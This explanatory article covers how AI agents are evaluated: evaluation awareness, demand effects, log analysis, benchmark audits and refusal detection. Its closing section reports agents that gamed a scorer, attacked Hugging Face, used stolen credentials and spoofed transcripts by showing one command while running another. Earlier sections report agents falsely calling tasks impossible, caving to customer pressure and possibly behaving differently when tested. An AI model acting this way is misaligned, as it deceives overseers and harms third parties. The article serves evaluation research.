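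Building and checking a safe imitation takes time, and outside evaluators often have very little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had an agreement to test OpenAI's Astra for five working days before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio responded by testing less. An evaluator of hacking ability with the same four days would also have to decide how many to spend making sure the agent couldn't get out of the imitation.

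## How knowing about the test changes behaviour

A scripted traveller or an imitation network can replace a real one only to the extent that the participant treats it as real. People in a study usually know they are in one because someone asked for their consent. An AI agent often isn't told, but it may infer from the material it receives that it is being tested.

### Why a traveller might act differently in a study

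Suppose the traveller in the airline's usability laboratory spends twice as long on the fare conditions as she would at home. Thinking aloud may have slowed her down, which would be an effect of the procedure.

She may also be reading carefully because she knows that somebody is studying her. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where it supposedly first appeared. Or she may have guessed that the airline hopes to show how clear its new conditions are, and be trying hard to understand them. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants learn what the researcher expects to find. They include rumours, how the researcher recruited people, and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will suspect that the researcher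 expects a change.

An evaluator needs a different comparison to detect each effect. Comparing travellers who talk while they work with travellers who work silently shows how much the talking matters, but both groups know they are in a study. To measure the effect of being studied, the airline would need times from customers at home who don't know that anyone will analyse their times. To measure the effect of guessing the purpose, it could tell some participants that it expects the form to be easy and others that it expects the form to be hard.

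Researchers often don't distinguish clearly between these effects. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) found only seven studies that had set out to measure demand characteristics outside the laboratory, one of which used the term interchangeably with "Hawthorne effect". The paper suggested that researchers stop using "demand characteristics" without qualifying the term.

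### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled telephone relays and wound wire coils. In the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most researchers believed they had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that the famous pattern, in which output rose whenever the lighting changed, was fictional. The engineers always changed the lights before work on a Monday, and output did rise sharply from Saturday to Monday. But it rose just as much when the lights stayed the same, because Saturday output was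 always low.

In the first year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer, as one would expect from a Hawthorne effect. The next year, the engineers experimented in only one of the three rooms, but output also rose substantially in the other two and fell in all three the following summer. The workers were probably just less productive in summer.

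Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running, but this difference disappeared once they compared only days in the same room and month. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

Later research gives little reason to expect an effect of any particular size. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies, nearly all in health, of whether people change their behaviour when someone observes them or asks them about it. Twelve found at least some evidence that they do. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.30, so a behaviour that half of people would show anyway would rise to about 54%. Five randomised trials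 alone gave an odds ratio of 1.06, with an interval that included no effect. The reviewers doubted there was a single effect to measure, because the studies covered everything from filling in a questionnaire to having an observer in the room.

The size of the measured effect also varies with the quality of the studies. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, pooled 15 newer studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. It was 1.04 in the eight higher-quality studies, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.09, and 1.79 in the seven lower-quality ones. Their definition of the Hawthorne effect also includes the tendency of unusually interested people to volunteer, which makes the participants unrepresentative but doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

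The airline therefore has no standard correction to apply to its laboratory times. It has to measure the difference for its own form.

### Acting on a guess about the purpose

Orne was struck by how much people will do for an experimenter. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?" When he asked others to take part in an experiment and then do five push-ups, they asked "Where?" He also gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and told them to tear up every sheet they completed. They kept going for several hours and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal demonstrations, with only three or four people in each group.

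In a more controlled experiment, Orne tested his suspicion that release forms and a "panic button" produced some of the symptoms seen in sensory deprivation studies, which shut people away from light and sound. He put participants in a well-lit room for four hours with a sandwich and iced water, without any sensory deprivation. Some signed release forms and had a red panic button, while ten others had no button and were told they were a control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the button changed in the direction associated with sensory deprivation. Only six of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold.

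People may also resist an expectation. Orne suspected that very obvious cues make them overcorrect in an effort to be honest, so the bias can go either way. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, pooled 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated what participants believed about the hypothesis. On average, participants shifted about a fifth of a standard deviation towards the expected result (g = 0.21), but the predicted range for a new study ran from a moderate shift away from it (−0.46) to a large shift towards it (0.89).

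In some studies, people learn what the researcher expects and don't change their behaviour. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, recruited 2,252 people through Prolific. In one experiment, 751 participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger, and some first read what the researchers expected.

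| What participants read | Thought the researchers expected a large gift | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| We expect you to give more than you normally would | 57% | 35 cents |
| Nothing about expectations | 14% | 32 cents |
| We expect you to give less than you normally would | 7% | 31 cents |

The message changed many people's beliefs about the hypothesis, but any change in their gifts was too small to detect. The other two experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes towards a group, also found no reliable effect. A small effect remains possible, and blunter messages can change behaviour. Woodley and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which telling people "You will do us a favor if..." shifted their behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

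### Asking a model whether it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. Suppose the airline's agent notices that every customer in the database has the same postcode. There are three possibilities, each requiring separate evidence: the agent may recognise a test and never mention it, it may write in its chain of thought that the request looks artificial but handle it as usual, or it may refuse a refund that it would have paid to a real customer.

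The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the ranking measure that Ferrara also used for altered runs. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

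Those figures come from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, who revised the method and applied it to 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, coded each answer v as 1 for "test" or 0 for "real use", and averaged them:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + ... + v_K) / K

If a model answers "test" to four of five questions about the refund chat, the chat scores 0.8. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three companies' families did best, so later models may do better.

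The wording of the question greatly affected whether GPT-5.4 identified tasks as tests. When Li and colleagues asked it about the motivation behind some software and office tasks, it almost never called them tests, scoring 0.00 to 0.05. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it scored above 0.89. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain work that somebody would want done. But an evaluator who asked only one of these questions would misjudge what the model could recognise.

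The choice of real transcripts also affects the score. Every model that read them judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. In a comparison of six models, the identity of the model that produced a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A model may therefore appear to recognise tests partly because it recognises a writing style.

Asking a model whether it is being tested may also suggest the idea to it. If the question raises suspicion equally for all transcripts, AUROC is unaffected because their ranking stays the same. AUROC does not correct for the problem if the question raises suspicion more for ambiguous conversations.

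Li and colleagues treat their score as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This is plausible only if they asked good enough questions and the model answered honestly, and nobody has tested whether it did. Orne had the same difficulty with people. Participants know that admitting they guessed the study's purpose may spoil their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either, so both have a reason not to discuss it. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

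### Reading the model's reasoning

A model may bring up the test without prompting. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that a passage might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues cite later cases in which such remarks were common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic describes a rise in such reasoning from 20% to 80% over the course of training. OpenAI's o3 developed this kind of reasoning during training aimed only at capabilities, so it can arise without training on safety tests.

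How often models show signs of test awareness varies widely between models and tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, collected 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models on an honesty test. An LLM judge found some sign of awareness in 6.1% of answers from Olmo3-32B and 0.17% from Nemotron3-49B, and rated nearly all of these signs as weak or ambiguous. The rate was 0.9% for an early version of Olmo3-32B, before fine-tuning.

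These rates are best read as minimums, since a chain of thought can leave out things that affected the answer. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise some. A mention also doesn't prove that a model believes it is being tested. An agent may write "this could be a test, but I should treat the customer as real", and a judge that looks for the word "test" would count it.

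An evaluation can still be hard to interpret when the model often talks about being in a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

### Looking for recognition inside the model

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for signs of recognition in the activations. Heidari and colleagues started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained a line such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a line such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt and averaged the differences:

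v = (1/16) × Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

The result is a direction in the model's activations. The researchers measure how far a new prompt's activation lies along that direction, and a low value suggests that the model represents the prompt as a test. In each of the six models, this measure separated real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the model's best layer.

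This doesn't establish that the models recognised the honesty test as a test, because its questions differ from real conversations in topic and style as well as purpose. The researchers checked that a random direction separated the prompts less well, but a direction that tracked formal writing could also have passed this check.

The internal signal also failed to predict which prompts would make a model mention testing. Its correlation with those mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction. However, the data could not have shown a strong relationship, because so few answers mention testing. If about 6% of answers do, even a probe that ranked all of those first would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.4. For Nemotron, the maximum is about 0.07.

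Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations of four of the models towards the evaluator side while the models were writing. This raised the judge's rating of awareness, with the largest increase ranging from 0.2 to 1.5 points across the models on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore affect what a model says about testing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also becomes more honest, or more careful with refunds.

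### A file path that gave the test away

To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, an evaluator has to compare behaviour with and without a cue that could reveal the test. Such cues can get in by accident. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents, exposed the full path of the evaluation's files, which included a folder called "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later.

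When a tool call fails, the error message with the file path becomes part of the model's input. From then on, the input contains evidence that the model is in a benchmark, even if the instructions never mention one.

The leak shows that models had this information, but not that any of them used it. To test whether they did, every task could be run twice, once with the original path and once with a neutral one such as "/app/", keeping the rest of the error the same. If agents refuse more harmful requests with the original path, the word "benchmark" in it caused the difference. Comparing runs that contained an error with runs that didn't would be misleading, because an agent whose tool has just failed has other reasons to change course.

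The airline can do the same with its refund test by running two versions with the same request and policy. In the first, the records have placeholder names and inconsistent dates, while in the second they resemble those of its real customers. If the agent pays 2% of forbidden refunds in the first version and 6% in the second, the first version makes it look safer than it is.

Li and colleagues list studies in which researchers changed models' internal activations. Strengthening or removing the directions associated with evaluation awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is good evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour, although changing the activations may also affect things unrelated to the test.

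Knowing about a test can make a model behave better or worse. It may behave well because it believes somebody is checking, or badly because it believes a simulated customer can't lose any money. It may also underperform on purpose in a test of its abilities. Until an evaluator compares the two versions, nobody knows whether the score is too high or too low.

### Does a recognised test say anything about deployment?

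A sceptic might argue that the airline's agent knows it is in a test, so its refusals reveal nothing about how it will treat paying customers. The argument has several premises that need evidence:

1. The agent recognised this test, during the run.
2. Recognition changed how it handled the request.
3. It will not have the same suspicion with real customers.

A high AUROC supports the first premise only indirectly, because it measures how well a model sorts finished transcripts when asked to. The second premise doesn't follow from the first. People in the dollar experiment didn't give more when they learned what the researchers expected. The third premise is easy to overlook, and it may not hold. No model in Li and colleagues' study separated tests from real use perfectly, so some real conversations look like tests, and an agent that is often suspicious may be equally careful in both.

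Even if all three premises are true, "nothing" is too strong. Suppose the agent pays a forbidden refund in 2% of test runs and, in the worst case, never does so when it recognises the test. If r is the observed rate and q is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, the rate in the other runs is r / (1 − q). That rate is 2.5% if the agent recognises the test in 20% of runs, 10% if it does so in 80%, and 100% if it does so in 98%. In the last case, the same 2% result would fit an agent that pays every forbidden refund when it doesn't recognise the test. The calculation assumes that the runs are otherwise alike, and the evaluator can't observe q directly, but it shows why moderate awareness weakens a result and near-certain awareness can make it almost worthless.

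If an agent solves a difficult problem in a test it recognises, it has the ability to solve it, unless it used its knowledge of the test to cheat. A failure is less conclusive, because the agent may not have tried. In tests of conduct, good results deserve more suspicion than bad ones. If an airline's agent pays a forbidden refund because it thinks the customer is imaginary, the airline should still worry, since the agent might one day think the same of a real customer.

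Realistic tests make it less likely that a model can tell it is being tested. One method, proposed by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, is to take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Nearly everything the model reads is then genuine. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier replies remained even when they regenerated the last nine messages, so the method may still leave some cues.

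Paired versions can show that a particular cue changes behaviour, and by how much. If both versions give the same result, the evaluator learns only that the cues that differed had little effect. The agent might have recognised both versions as tests from something they share, such as a tool that no airline would provide. Before interpreting the lack of a change in behaviour, Woodley and colleagues checked that their messages had changed participants' beliefs. The airline can run a similar check by asking the model, in separate runs, which version looks more like a test. If the model finds both equally artificial, the comparison provides little evidence about deployment.

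Even a very realistic test cannot prove that an agent believed it was unobserved. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned, according to NPR, that developers are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. But he thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing a goal beyond it.

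The two views are compatible because they concern different risks. An agent that refuses refunds more often when it notices a placeholder name is reacting to a cue, which the airline can find and remove. An agent that deliberately behaved well until it was sure the customers were real would check more details as the test improved. To catch such an agent, the airline would also have to examine its refund decisions after release, when any mistake affects a real customer.

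## Recorded logs and what they can show

Evaluators use logs to compare two versions of a refund test or to review an agent's refund decisions after release. A log is any record a session produces. Logs of people and logs of agents omit different information.

### What a log contains

In a usability laboratory, software stores the traveller's timestamped clicks and keystrokes, a video captures her screen, an eye tracker estimates where she is looking, and a microphone records what she says. These records come from separate devices, so someone has to line them up by time to tell what she was looking at during a long pause.

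Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the policy, the list of tools and the scaffold's settings. The execution is the sequence of messages, tool calls, results and errors, plus the reasoning if the developer releases it. The outputs include the final answer and its grading. Graders make mistakes, so the log should contain what the grader received, its rubric and its decision.

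The entries below are invented, but they show what each kind of record would leave out of the refund session.

| Record | What it might contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | The traveller selects "other", waits 40 seconds and presses "submit" | What she was doing for 40 seconds |
| Screen video | The fare conditions are open beside the form | Whether she read them |
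| Gaze | Her eyes rest on "non-refundable" | Whether she thinks the word applies to the fare or the seat |
| Speech | "Basic... can I even do this" | Anything she thought but didn't say |
| Agent's inputs | The refund policy, thirteen tools, the traveller's first message | What the model learned about refunds in training |
| Agent's execution | It looks up the ticket, finds a basic fare and refuses | Steps the model took without writing them down |
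| Agent's outputs and grading | The database is unchanged and the run passes | Whether the agent would refuse again, and whether the answer key is right |

If an agent's log contains all the inputs and tool results, an evaluator can restore the conversation to the moment before a refusal, let the agent continue 20 times and count the refusals. A recording of a person can't be used this way, because nobody can return the person to an earlier moment with no memory of what they did next.

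A very long log can still lack the information needed to interpret an agent's behavior. Suppose the scaffold shortens the policy to fit the model's input limit, but the log stores only the full version. The agent will then appear to ignore a rule that it never received.

### Seven steps from transcripts to a finding

Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing logs and illustrate it with a hacking test on which models had done unexpectedly badly. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text called the flag.

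1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the low scores.
2. **Prepare a database.** They removed empty and incomplete runs and made the labels consistent, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models on 15 challenges.
3. **Explore the logs.** They read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents that called key steps too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few such cases but missed refusals in other words.
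4. **Refine the question.** "Can we trust the scores?" became "Did agents fail because they refused?" The researchers listed signs of refusal, including indirect ones such as drifting into some other activity.
5. **Develop a scanner.** A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs. They used an LLM judge, which sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal without any attempt at the task.
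6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled a sample by hand and compared those labels with the judge's.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model. They could also have rerun the affected tasks or tested whether refusing predicted failure.

A keyword search would also miss some refusals in the airline's logs. An agent that writes "That fare doesn't qualify" has refused the refund without using "sorry" or "not able". The judge also had to read each transcript to the end, because an agent may object at first and then do the task. In early trials, the judge sometimes started solving the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers clarified its instructions.

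The validation was weaker than the judge's near-perfect agreement with the hand labels suggests. Only one person labelled the sample. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal. They then checked the revised judge against the same sample. They also name two different models as the judge and give two different sizes for the sample, so a reader can't tell exactly what they tested.

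The new definition works only if the challenges are solvable. If a benchmark has broken tasks, an agent's accurate report of a fault would count as a refusal.

### How much proof a finding needs

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis. An evaluator should first decide what the analysis is meant to establish: whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did something dangerous. This choice determines which mistakes matter most. If the airline is looking for agents that delete customers' bookings, a false alarm takes a few minutes to read, but a missed case could be serious. If it wants to know whether looking up the fare first makes success more likely, both kinds of mistake can distort the answer.

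The evaluator should next check that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. For example, nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all its instructions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, such gaps often stop an analysis from working.

The evaluator then needs a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. The rubric should start with a broad question and become more specific as the evaluator reads transcripts. People should check the resulting labels, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. The refusal study's second check did not meet this standard.

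The last principle is to measure how the labels relate to success. If agents take shortcuts almost only in runs that fail anyway, the shortcuts can't have raised the score much. An evaluator can estimate how much a behaviour matters with a risk ratio, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. If the airline's agent succeeds in 60 of 80 runs where it looks up the fare and in 10 of 20 where it doesn't, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5. The agent may look up fares more often in easy cases, though, so Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

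### Success every time

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customers. The benchmark's most commonly reported score is pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. This score matters to an airline because an agent that handles a request correctly four times out of five will keep making mistakes with real customers.

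The formula is:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)]

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs of task i, and cᵢ is the number of those runs that succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For each task, the fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

Take one task with four successes in five runs. There are ten ways to choose two of the runs, and six of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. There is only one way to choose all five, and that group includes the failure, so pass^5 is 0. (Squaring the 80% success rate would give 0.64, but with so few runs this method overestimates the true chance on average.)

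When each task has exactly five runs, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent got right every time. The measure is harsh because one mistake by the simulated customer in any of the five conversations can make the task count as a failure.

### Auditing the airline tasks

The audit used runs by agents built on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks on which all the agents together succeeded less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these patterns to find suspect tasks and write a rubric.

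Two LLM judges then applied the rubric to failed runs using Docent, a Transluce tool for searching transcripts and asking questions about them. The judges used the transcript, the policy and the answer key to decide whether the agent had followed the policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted, and if so, whether a fault in the task explained the failure. The researchers checked each question by hand afterwards and rejected many of the faults the judges had flagged.

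Of the 50 tasks, 25 turned out to be faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. One of these required the agent to cancel a basic economy booking although the customer met none of the conditions for cancelling, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, including an upgrade tool that changed the price of a ticket but not the cabin.

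Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

The agents did not do any better on the remaining tasks than before. If the average is 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 that remain, the discarded tasks must have averaged about 1.6%:

(25 × 40.0 + 25 × 1.6) / 50 = 20.8

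Removing half the tasks can at most double the average, here to 41.6%, and the average after the audit came close to that limit. Faults that made the discarded tasks impossible to pass would explain this, but removing the 25 hardest tasks from a sound benchmark could have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues used very low success as one sign of a suspect task, so part of the rise may come from selection.

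The rubric also required the judges to stop if a run had passed, so they could find faults that make a good agent fail but not faults that let a bad agent pass. The airline tasks also have faults that let a bad agent pass, since an agent can pass many of them by doing nothing. Correcting only the faults that lower scores will raise the average score.

The best evidence for the audit is that anyone can check many of the faults by comparing the answer key with the policy, without looking at a score. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks and marked 24 as faulty, 20 of which were among the audit's 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own. Both teams may have paid more attention to tasks that agents often fail, but that alone wouldn't make the answer key contradict the policy.

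Most of the faults are therefore probably real, and 40.0% is a fair estimate of how these agents do on the other 25 tasks. It can't be used to estimate their score on all 50 with the faulty ones repaired, because the repaired tasks might be harder than the rest. Measuring that score would require repairing the faulty tasks and running the agents again.

### Agents that give in to pressure

The audit also covered behaviour that the pass^5 score doesn't distinguish. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent refused or had reason to refuse, the customer pressed it, and the agent then granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

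Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to a customer who insisted. An agent that can't find a reservation annoys a customer, but an agent that pays anyone who insists loses the airline money, especially once travellers find out.

The transcripts don't fully support Kirgis and colleagues' prediction that such agents would probably do catastrophically badly with real customers who push back. Under the rubric, a violation counts as the result of persuasion if it follows the pressure and gives the customer what they asked for, but the agent might have made the same payment after a single polite request. The airline could test this by running each task with both a customer who insists and one who asks only once. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are also too few to show how often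 the agent would give in to real ones.

### Would better benchmarks make logs unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to the claim that credible evaluation requires log analysis. One is that designers should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and that foreseeing them gets harder as tasks get longer. In one hacking test, for example, agents found the flags in solutions posted online. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools to find and fix cheating in the center's own evaluations.

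The airline audit partly supports this objection, because somebody could have found the conflicts between the policy and the answer key before any agent took the test. But checking the documents would not have revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

Kirgis and colleagues answer another objection, that only the outcome matters and not how an agent reaches it, by arguing that a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix software issues, some agents could look ahead in the project's history to a version in which somebody had already fixed the problem. An agent could pass by copying that fix, but an agent helping a programmer with a new bug has no later version to copy from.

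A harder objection to answer is that reading long transcripts requires LLM judges, which make mistakes, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. They also think that reading a few logs closely is more informative than additional runs.

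A recorded log is plausibly enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent paid a refund after the customer insisted. It is less convincing when no person has time to read the run and the evaluator has to use a model to find out what happened.

### Reading 6,390 transcripts

Some problems in a large collection of logs can be found without having an AI read them. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times.

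The analysts first read failed runs from ten tasks and wrote down what looked odd. They then took counts across the whole collection. When they plotted transcript lengths, they found that about 30% of the transcripts from a model they call B4 were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the apology into the tool for submitting flags, and it called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

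Anyone who saw only B4's score would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill. As UK AISI points out, nobody can say whether a model could solve a task it never tried. Keyword searches worked better here than in the study by Dubois and colleagues because B4 kept using almost the same sentence.

The log also showed that the test had not run quite as its designers intended. The scaffold expected a tool call in every message and sent a prompt to continue when there was none. A count of tool calls showed that three models included one in fewer than 75% of their messages, so they used up part of their budget on these prompts. Two other models wrote very little reasoning even though the evaluators had set reasoning to "high".

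To find models that gave up without openly refusing, UK AISI had an LLM label messages from ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. On the unsolved tasks, three models spent 20% to 60% of their messages saying the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. One ended by thanking the user for participating and saying goodbye. These percentages are rough, because the labelling model was given one message at a time and the analysts didn't check its labels. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and the newest two almost never gave up in this way.

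### Following one run of almost 13 million tokens

Short failures can be collected and counted, but a single long run can be too much for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that UK AISI released in October for following such a run. It builds on Inspect Scout, the open-source library that Dubois and colleagues used for their refusal example. Docent lets a person explore transcripts by asking it questions, while Transect applies the same categories and settings to every run of a given kind of test.

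Transect first extracts facts that need no interpretation, such as when the agent started a helper or how many tokens it used. An LLM judge then labels the agent's activities, using categories the evaluator defined in advance. The report puts both on one timeline, and a reader can click any label to see the passage it is based on.

In one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper. Its brief came from a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers. A coordinating agent started helpers 79 times, and the helpers accounted for 89% of the tokens.

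The timeline begins with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions and ends with repeated drafting and reviewing of the paper. That drafting and reviewing used about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. The judge labelled only two of the coordinator's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

This may mean that the agent had few ideas, as the people who originally ran the test also observed. But each output could have only one label, so a hypothesis inside a debugging message would have counted as debugging. The labels also cover only the coordinator, which did about a tenth of the writing. In both cases labelled as hypothesising, the coordinator passed the work to a helper, which might have formed hypotheses that the count does not include.

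The same model labelled every output five times and chose the same activity all five times for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but the model could have made the same mistake each time, and Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels for comparison. They say one run can't establish how good the agent is at research, or whether the operator's messages and the scaffold caused any of its behaviour.

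Checks that don't depend on a judge are easier to interpret. The researchers searched public registries for the references in the agent's paper and the human one. They could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with four of the 69 in the human paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a source, but someone should check those 18 before relying on the agent's paper.

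The logs also record 922 cases in which agents opened files that others had written. In 558 of them, the researchers couldn't tell why the agent read the file. These records have the same weakness as the traveller's gaze, because opening a file doesn't show that the agent used its contents.

### When the agents can alter the log

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on logs to explain how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the agents' unauthorised board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning.

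Investigators could use the logs to examine the agents' motives, which they could not determine from the damage alone. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

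METR tested how complete its transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased recent steps, so the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity.

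The transcripts also came from a search for the board's address, so they can show what agents did after finding the board, but not how the tens of thousands of agents in the experiment behaved in general.

A traveller in a usability laboratory can't edit the recording of her screen, but the agents tried to alter their logs because they thought the scorer would read them. Some found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of the changes were small, obvious experiments. METR found no sign that an agent had erased earlier entries, but it can't rule this out, since a successful deletion might leave no trace.

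The agents seldom tried to hide their reasoning, even when it described how to falsify the rest of the log. METR suggests the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't look at the reasoning. If evaluators start to score agents on its content, agents may hide it more often.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

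METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also warns that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose. But without AI help, nobody could have covered this much material in six days.

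The terms of the investigation set further limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report mentions every important redaction. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but it acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text. OpenAI allowed METR to quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so readers have to take much of METR's account of the agents' motives on trust.

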